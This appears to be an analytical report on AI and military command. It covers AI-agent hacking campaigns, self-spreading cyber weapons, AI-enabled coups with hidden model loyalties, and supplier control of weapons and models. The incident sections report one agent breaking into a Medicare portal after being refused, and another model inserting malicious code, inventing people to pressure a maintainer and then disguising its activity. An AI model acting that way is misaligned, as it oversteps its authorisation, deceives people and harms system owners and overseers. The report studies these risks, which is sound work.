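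The agents succeeded more through persistence than ingenuity. A government system exposed a list of valid usernames, and many of the passwords were predictable. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that the agents also searched program code for unknown flaws, but nothing they found there led to a confirmed way in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker whose AI agent searched for targets and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from what he did by hand.

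In the cheapest of these campaigns, which began in late September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker set agents on more than 1,200 commercial websites and got into more than 100 of them. He used Cairn, a free platform for running AI agents, and his instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who found the hacker's console exposed on the internet, estimated the cost at roughly $5,000. That is about $4 for each site targeted and, as NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports, about $50 per break-in.

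A successful break-in typically took the agents 23 hours. A professional charging $60 an hour would cost nearly $1,400 for the same time. A person might need more or fewer hours, but few attackers would pay that much to get into a website of unknown value. Some of the websites were worth little. One held only product support information, and a supplier ran another. Reuters, which identified the victims, could not establish how much data the hacker took.

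### ARTEX and the American agencies

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a platform that uses AI agents to test a network's defences. On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using it since at least August against targets in government, defence, finance and other sectors. In the fastest cases, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the FBI named no American agency among the victims and did not blame China.

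On 30 November the cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools, including some at federal civilian agencies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the agencies.

On 4 December The New York Times reported that anonymous officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to break into systems at several agencies, including the CIA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy denied it and spoke of "disinformation for political purposes", according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Because anyone could download ARTEX, its use is very weak evidence of who was behind a break-in. But private companies have separately tied Chinese groups to the tool. The security company CrowdStrike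 says a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used it against more than 200 organisations. Microsoft blames a China-aligned group, Storm-0940, for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers using Claude Code, 2025 | about 30 | several | unknown |
| Vapor Panda using ARTEX, 2026 | over 200 | at least 9 | about 4% |
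| Storm-0940 using ARTEX, 2026 | over 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% |
| Hacker using Cairn, 2026 | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 8% |

The ARTEX counts come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, and they are minimums, since some victims may not have noticed. At these rates, agents fail against most of their targets. A thief can accept that, because any 100 companies out of 1,200 will do. An attacker who needs one particular battery gains much less from a low average success rate, especially if the battery is better protected than an online shop.

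The battery's suppliers are easier to reach. If 50 companies made its parts, and their websites were as weak as those the Cairn hacker attacked, an attacker could expect to get into about four of them for around $200. He would still have to get from a website to the engineers' computers.

No public account of these campaigns describes an attacker reaching a weapon or a classified command network. The CIA system handled open-source intelligence, gathered from public and commercial sources. A person familiar with the breach told the Associated Press that it involved no classified information. An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which was also affected, said there had been no disruption to "critical capabilities or classified systems", according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). In an earlier case in 2025, a criminal used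 Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations and stole government-regulated defence files, as Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* reports. Such files might help someone understand a weapon, but the criminal was seeking a ransom.

Of the reported victims, the FBI's National Crime Information Center is the closest to a security system. Police across the United States use this database to check for wanted people and stolen cars. Investigators have not established what the hackers obtained, and nobody has publicly reported any altered records.

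### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is "no single answer" to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Events since then have strengthened the arguments for both views.

The argument that AI favours attackers rests on its ability to examine many more targets. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only automated scans. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI agents remove this protection because they can examine every old application and forgotten web page. Making more attempts helps attackers most when each has its own small chance of success, as when each targets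 a different crew, and least when every attempt meets the same sound software.

Speed is the other advantage. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roth notes that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can take an hour. A military commander could need longer, because shutting down an air-defence battery to remove an intruder leaves the airspace open.

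Defenders can argue that agents have only made existing kinds of attack faster. According to CISA, tools like ARTEX don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Stronger logins, quick repairs and separated networks should therefore still work. ARTEX also produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, and defenders can set traps for it, such as fake servers that no legitimate user would visit. But these signs help only if operators notice them, and in the American weapons tests, operators missed an intrusion that one team had deliberately made obvious.

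Defenders can use the same models, sometimes before attackers get them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave security companies early access to Claude Mythos, which Rapid7 used to test networks for weaknesses. A system's owner has a further advantage because it can give an agent the design documents, the program code and a copy of the system to practise on. In principle, the owner could find and repair most of the flaws before an outsider found one.

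That argument is weaker for weapons than for websites. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but a military may have to test a change to a missile system for months before trusting it. One American weapon programme had fixed only one of 20 known flaws. Over the next few years AI could easily find flaws in weapons faster than their owners can repair them, and the side that gains access to the equipment will benefit.

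Rushing to defend against AI-equipped attackers can also disrupt systems. In November 2026 an internal network that the National Security Agency uses for classified communications went offline for a time, and several large companies also had failures. The administration said the outages were not a coordinated attack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed them largely on the rush to patch systems before AI-equipped hackers could exploit them, according to KSL's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*. If that also explains the NSA outage, hurried patching interrupted a classified network that no hacker is publicly known to have reached.

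### The obstacles that remain

Sulmeyer expects AI to affect his other two constraints too, but to different degrees. Secrecy rules mostly depend on how governments organise themselves, and a better hacking agent does not authorise a commander to know about an operation. Criminals have no such rules, but they have less reason to target an air-defence battery.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists short-lived capabilities and hard-to-predict effects among the traditional features of cyber conflict. AI could help attackers predict effects by building a simulation of the target from stolen documents and rehearsing the attack on it. The simulation would be only as accurate as the documents, and an error that crashes a website might make a launcher lock itself. Planners are also testing AI as a strategist. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise about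 a Taiwan crisis in which the think tank had an AI agent play Beijing against members of Congress. Such an exercise can explore what a state might choose to attack, but not whether the attack would work on real equipment.

Isolation from outside networks is the obstacle that most clearly distinguishes weapons from the systems in these cases. ARTEX has to contact an AI model elsewhere, usually over the internet. An attacker who uses a memory stick to get malware onto an isolated network cannot steer it from outside, so he has to anticipate what it will encounter. Just Security describes a possible way around this, which is to install a small AI model on the compromised machine to make decisions there. Google has already reported early forms of malware that uses AI.

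Such a model would have to run on whatever computer it reached. An old launch controller has far too little computing power for the strongest models, but a modern command post with its own AI servers would be a much better host. Militaries that install powerful computers on their isolated networks to run their own models may also be giving an intruder's model somewhere to run.

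## Could a state's own AI agents, or the insiders who run them, slip out of its command?

States install their own AI agents on military networks, and could lose command of them even if no intruder breaks in. An agent built to attack foreign networks could keep spreading after its operators want it to stop. An agent with an ordinary task could break into a system that nobody told it to touch. Even if agents follow orders perfectly, an official or engineer could use them against the state.

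### Cyber weapons that spread

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the fullest argument that a state could permanently lose control of an AI cyber weapon, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They describe agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without supervision, and they expect states to want them as a way to coerce other countries by threatening their electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", a fail-deadly design that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. They think this would appeal most to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. They expect an arms race in which states field these agents before testing them fully.

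As long as the agent runs on one computer, its operators can switch it off. If it copies itself to computers around the world, they have to find every copy, and most of those computers belong to someone else. The agent might also split its model into pieces and store each piece on several machines, so that the remaining machines could replace any piece that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar conclude that defenders might never be certain they had removed all of it.

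Dubber and Lazar consider a rogue armed drone a much smaller problem, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition and nobody maintains it. They compare losing one to an industrial accident. That seems right for a drone but less so for a missile, which needs fuel only once. The missile that India launched by accident in 2022 crashed after less than four minutes over Pakistan, and it would have done far more harm with a warhead. Dubber and Lazar answer that states can fit their most powerful weapons with physical controls and human overrides.

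Software also depends on supplies, because a strong AI model needs special chips. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, and running it takes several high-end AI chips, so most computers that an agent could break into would be unable to run it. Dubber and Lazar suggest that the agent could run on idle chip clusters or neglected cryptocurrency farms and leave only tiny programs elsewhere. They admit that a model split between distant machines would be slow, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

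Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that, in Anthropic's experiments, agents were able to set up a model on different hardware and replicate across a network. The number of computers that can run an escaped agent therefore probably limits it more than its ability to copy itself does. A smaller model could run on many more computers, but it would be worse at judging what to attack.

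Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to survive without human help. They argue that computers communicate in well-defined formats, so an agent on a network has less to misunderstand than a robot on a road. They cite two programs from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt.

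Those programs show that states can already lose control of cyber weapons without AI. WannaCry spread using an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and leakers had published. The United States and Britain say Russia's military launched NotPetya against Ukraine, but it also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. A researcher halted most of WannaCry within a day by triggering an off switch in its code, but an AI agent that tried something else whenever defenders blocked it would be harder to stop with a single discovery like that.

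One of Dubber and Lazar's premises is already dated. In 2025 they judged that AI tools could handle every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides how to achieve the aim and does it. They called this fully autonomous decision-making "the weakest link". In 2026 models completed whole simulated attacks by themselves, and the agents that attacked Taiwan worked through government networks for four days with little supervision. The last stage is no longer much of a barrier if a person names the target.

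Strategic judgement may still be an obstacle for AI agents when the goal is vague. In Dubber and Lazar's example, a government tells an agent only to disrupt an election. The agent learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the database the day before printing. No agent is publicly known to have made such a judgement in a real attack. But poor judgement would not make an escaped agent safer, because an agent that can break into networks without understanding what they are for could shut down a hospital by mistake.

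### The US Army's programme

The closest public match to these weapons is ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's plan for agents that enter an enemy network, copy themselves and later erase themselves. The Army presented it to companies in June 2026 and received 65 proposals. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five companies made presentations in October and that the Army picked one, which it hasn't publicly named. The prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after work was to start, according to slides from June. That date was probably too early, because the contract was still to come in October. No working tool is publicly known.

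The stealth the Army plans for its agents would make them harder to control. The agents are supposed to report back as little as possible and hide any transmissions they have to make, according to Help Net Security's report on documents obtained by The Intercept. An agent that rarely contacts its operators has few chances to receive an order to stop, so the Army would have to rely mostly on what it had set beforehand, such as the triggers that determine what an agent attacks and the instruction to erase itself. If one copy in a hundred failed to erase itself, an attack that made 500 copies would leave about five behind.

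William Marcellino, who researches military AI at RAND, doubts that agents can handle the judgement calls they would be given. According to Tom's Hardware, he says the military trusts 19-year-old Marines with loaded weapons because they know enough about the world to recognise a bad idea, and that public AI technology lacks that knowledge.

The Army says its current practice is much more cautious. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His staff train agents for particular jobs, check their work daily and give them more freedom as they prove reliable. He also said none of the agents "have strayed to this point", as The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of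 AI agents* reports.

That record is encouraging, but it comes from agents that people were checking in peacetime, and the Army may not check agents as closely in a war. After a wargame about a Pacific conflict with executives from 14 technology companies, it began considering a policy that would allow agents more autonomy as the danger grows, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The Army is considering this because thousands of automated attacks could arrive faster than people can respond, the same problem that led air-defence crews to use automatic mode. An agent defending the Army's own network could do harm by mistaking an important system for an intruder and cutting it off.

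### Agents that exceed their instructions

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent broke in.

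Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent read internal program files, saw unpublished statistics and created a small test file on the server. Because the server carried out the agent's instructions, this was a takeover as well as a compromise, though only of an old website that held no patient records. Ministers called the impact minor.

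OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing billions of test and training runs, and told Australia on 10 September. It concluded that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had not accepted "no" for an answer. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

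The other incident happened during AISI's testing. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models through hacking challenges on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. Staff had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

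In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, apparently to solve its challenge. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone confronted it, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

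Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Its behaviour could have led to several of the nine. If so, Mythos 5 would look more prone to start such an attack than it was. The later agents' use of what an earlier one left behind is also worrying, because operators may not expect separate agents to cooperate.

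AISI took part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it thought models trained to behave well didn't need that instruction. These mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some went after real targets even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

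Anthropic judged its model more harshly, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October. It had also studied several earlier incidents in its own tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on measures of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it could not identify a single cause in the model's training. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common across its models over time.

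### Did the agents mean to do it?

The agents in both incidents chose harmful steps towards a goal someone had given them. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real. AISI initially described the evidence as mixed, and an agent that believes it is in a simulated network might reasonably treat everyone in it as part of the exercise.

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that makes this explanation less convincing. When researchers replayed the situation and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, but knowing this evidently did not stop it from attacking while it was working on a task.

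Neither incident shows an agent trying to free itself from its operators. The Australian agent was looking for the statistics it had been asked to find. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. This makes the problem easier to fix, because operators can narrow an agent's access and give it clearer instructions. However, an agent that breaks into a system while carrying out its task still harms that system's owner.

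AISI stressed that its test conditions were unlike normal public use. They were much closer to the conditions in a military hacking unit, which would also want filters off, access to outside networks and difficult targets. AISI's staff shut down every run within an hour of a security alert, but by then agents had been acting without authorisation for about three days. If an army took that long to notice, its agents could have attacked a neutral country's network without its knowledge.

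Newer models do not all behave better, which is a problem for the Pentagon as it hurries to field them. In the October replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so their behaviour in real operations might be worse. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

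### Insiders with obedient machines

In both incidents, the agents did things the people in charge did not want. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned with AI that does what the people in charge want. They examine how a small group could seize a state using future AI systems that are better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

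A coup today needs people, who can refuse to take part. In Moscow in 1991, army units refused to storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the 20 units are instead machines running copies of one model that obeys the plotter, they will all obey. The plotter doesn't have to persuade any commanders, and nobody who might warn the government hears the order.

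Officers deciding whether to join a coup watch each other, and many join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters try to look as if they have already won. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Machines would help plotters most at the start, when they would otherwise have to approach possible allies, any of whom could report them.

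Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law or the chain of command. He might do this openly and call it efficiency.
- **Hidden loyalties.** A developer could secretly train a model to serve him while it appears to serve its owner. This resembles a backdoor, but the model would have to pursue someone's interests in many situations, instead of giving one wrong answer to a trigger.
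- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, produce propaganda, find weak points in constitutional safeguards or hack the forces that might stop them.

Exclusive access to an AI, machines loyal to one leader, and hidden loyalties can reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access could ask the AI how to fill the army with loyal machines. The head of an AI company could use such access to plant hidden loyalties that nobody else's tools can detect.

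A leader who removes the risk of disobedience at home by making automated forces loyal only to him may also make a foreign takeover easier. If an army obeys whoever controls the president's account, a foreign intelligence service that steals the account controls the army. Human officers would probably question a strange order from the president, but machines designed not to question him would carry it out.

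### Objections to the coup argument

No army is close to running on machines alone. People still load, repair and transport weapons, so a robotic army whose human mechanics refused to help would face the same limits that Dubber and Lazar see in a single rogue drone. Their refusal might come too late to stop a coup, which can succeed in a few days, before the machines run out of supplies. It would matter more against a ruler who then had to govern by force for years.

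Competition between AI companies is a better reason for optimism, because it makes strong AI hard for one group to monopolise. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A plotter with the best closed model would therefore have only a short lead over opponents using open-weight ones. That might still be enough, because opponents can't undo a successful coup by catching up afterwards. Companies may also use stronger models internally than the ones they release, which would give insiders a longer lead.

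Nobody has publicly reported finding a hidden loyalty in a deployed model, and planting one would seem to need the help of many engineers, any of whom could report it. Davidson and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over research work and fewer people see how companies train their models. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, has reported that data poisoning may be easier than researchers believed. That finding concerns simple hidden behaviour, and training a model to secretly serve someone across many tasks without any tester noticing is probably much harder.

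Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The figure is an educated guess because there are no past cases, and it depends heavily on how soon AI reaches the level the argument assumes.

To make such a coup harder, Davidson and colleagues want companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers offers only limited protection against prompt injection, because models from different companies share weaknesses. It should work better against secret loyalties, since a developer who corrupts his own model can't easily corrupt competitors' models.

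Another proposal, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), is to make AI systems loyal to the law rather than to any person. Because copies of a model behave much alike, one that reliably refused illegal orders could do so across a whole force, which no human army has managed. But if the model wrongly judged a lawful order to be illegal, every unit might refuse it at once, and the army would fail the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A government would have to trust the model's legal judgement before allowing it to refuse orders, and a leader planning a coup could use the risk of mistakes to justify demanding a model that cannot refuse.

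## Who is in command when private companies build and run the systems?

Developers can refuse orders or train a model to refuse them. A company that sells a state a weapon, a satellite link or an AI model often keeps some control over it after delivery. The company may use that control by choice or on its home government's orders, and hackers who break into the company may use it too.

If a foreign manufacturer built the hypothetical air-defence battery, what the manufacturer could still do to it would depend on what the ministry agreed to when buying it.

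| What the manufacturer keeps | Can it stop the battery? | Can it change the battery? | Can it observe the battery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | At once, if they install automatically | Yes | Only if the software reports back |
| Cloud hosting | At once | Yes | Usually |
| Licence keys that expire | On the expiry date | It can lock functions | Only if the battery checks in |
| Terms of use | Only through a court or by ending the contract | No | No |
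| Spare parts | Over months | No | A little, from what the ministry orders |
| Data sent back to the maker | No | No | Yes |

Cloud hosting gives the manufacturer the most power, because the battery's software then runs on the manufacturer's computers. Terms of use give it very little, because a clause against using the battery abroad won't stop the launchers from working there. The ministry can decide how much power updates give the manufacturer. If the ministry's own staff test and install each update, the manufacturer can't change the battery overnight, but flaws take longer to fix.

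### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet service that the American company SpaceX runs. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Starlink had no coverage there, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an urgent request to turn it on. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched existing coverage off, but later corrected this. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

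In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had told engineers in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was retaking, including part of the Kherson region. It cited three people familiar with the order. Troops suddenly lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to encircle a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, this decision was worse for Ukraine's commanders than the first, because they can plan around a gap in coverage they know about but not one that opens during an attack.

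SpaceX has also used this power in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026 it worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to limit service there to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that were using smuggled ones.

### The F-35

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. Forbes reported it had also stopped updating the jamming equipment on Ukraine's F-16 fighters. European governments that had bought the F-35, an American stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, began to ask whether Washington could do the same to them. Some commentators claimed the jet had a remote "kill switch". The Pentagon's F-35 office and Belgium's military chief denied this, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

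The United States could make an ally's F-35s much less useful without a kill switch, by withholding data updates and spare parts. The jet's sensors use mission data files to recognise enemy radars, and specialists have to keep those files updated. Britain and Norway, among others, prepare their own files, but in laboratories at an American air base in Florida. The United States also owns the shared stock of spare parts. If an air force had 40 jets, and each month 10% of those still flying needed a part that never came, about 21 would be flying after six months (40 × 0.9^6). The ally's pilots would still control their jets, but they would have fewer of them and know less about the enemy.

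Supporters of the F-35 argue that Washington would ruin its arms exports if it disabled an ally's aircraft, and that Europe has no stealth fighter of its own to offer. These arguments are good when the ally and Washington have the same enemies, but weaker for Denmark, whose territory of Greenland President Trump wants. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35 for that reason. Washington would decide whether to disable the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, would have little say.

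### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence agencies had used since 2024, of seeking a veto. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

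On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and made it formal on 3 March.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter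 Claude during an operation. He also said its leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the department's case more calmly, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic hands over a finished model and afterwards cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Anthropic's limits on its use were purely contractual. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. She noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk,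 Michael had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law from the one in Lin's case. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also disagreed with Lin about the department's motive. In passages published in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they reasoned that it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed.

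Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority relied on two pieces of evidence. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Lin's account makes this evidence look thin. She describes refusals by the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic worked to fix. She could not tell what an unnamed Anthropic executive had objected to in the operation, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department he had no objection. But the court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

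The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology. Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered, but it decides what restrictions to train into the next one. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, the department would regularly accept its suppliers' latest choices. It can test each model first, but NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports government lawyers' argument that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials can't evaluate them like hardware. If the lawyers are right, the department has the same problem with suppliers that have agreed to all lawful uses.

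In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now label any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority's reasoning could apply to a company that can cut off customers for not paying, or one that can send software updates. That would cover a large share of the Pentagon's software suppliers.

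For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

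### Breaking in through the supplier

An attacker who breaks into a supplier may gain whatever control the supplier has kept over its products. In 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the key could control the robots and see through their cameras. Nearly 2,000 robots had connected to the service. Unitree shut it down and said hackers had illegally obtained the key. In 2023 US Marines had test-fired a rocket launcher from what appeared to be the same model.

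Researchers at the Spanish company Alias Robotics reported a milder problem in Unitree's G1 humanoid robot, which sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. That by itself allows only observation, but an army that used such robots as guards would reveal where it kept them and when they were running.

Foreign intelligence services badly want AI companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale developed by RAND. At that level, a company should withstand ordinary cyberattacks but not espionage by the most capable states. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models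 vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security on which companies and government must cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). Neither company disputed the rating in its reply. ProtoThema adds that tighter security could slow the companies as they compete to build more powerful models. A Pentagon that wants the newest models quickly therefore has reason to be ambivalent about tighter security.

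Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards and practise deceiving it in private, which would help them against any army that used the same model. They still couldn't give orders to the army's own copy. To do that, they would probably need to alter the model before delivery, which would require changing the company's files as well as reading them. RAND designed its scale to measure protection against theft, so the reported rating is weaker evidence of protection against tampering.

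### What a state can do about it

A state can own the system itself, but this is slow and expensive. IRIS², the European Union's planned alternative to Starlink, is to have about 290 satellites. When the contract was signed in December 2024, the system was expected to cost €10.6 billion and reach full service around 2030. SpaceX already had more than 6,000 satellites in orbit at the time. Ownership also doesn't protect a government from its own officials. The Soviet state owned all its weapons, but its defence minister still helped to cut off Gorbachev.

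Source-code escrow is much cheaper. An independent company stores the readable version of a program and releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The buyer still needs engineers who can understand the code, and the signing key that makes the weapon accept a new version. Suppliers of advanced weapons may also refuse to share their code. In 2009 the United States said it would not give the F-35's source code to any partner, including Britain, which had helped to pay for the jet. For an AI model, a state would need a copy of the weights, and chips to run them.

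A state can also buy from several suppliers, though it must then integrate and maintain each system separately. This protects it much less if the suppliers share a weakness, such as needing export permission from the same government. For example, a European air force that adds F-16s to its F-35s gets little protection against US export restrictions.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a state has already downloaded. But the state must pay for its own chips and staff and accept a model some months behind the best, and attackers can download the same model.

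Contract terms are the cheapest protection. A ministry can forbid remote shutdown, require long notice before support ends and make the supplier list the uses it forbids before the sale. After the Crimea refusal became widely known, Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, said the military would need assurances that commercial services would be available in wartime. But a contract can't stop the supplier's government from banning exports, and strict terms may drive away good suppliers, as the Anthropic dispute shows. A small state can probably best protect a missile battery by running all its software locally, installing updates itself and storing several months of spare parts, which would give the state time to find another supplier.

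### Is a refusal a loss of control?

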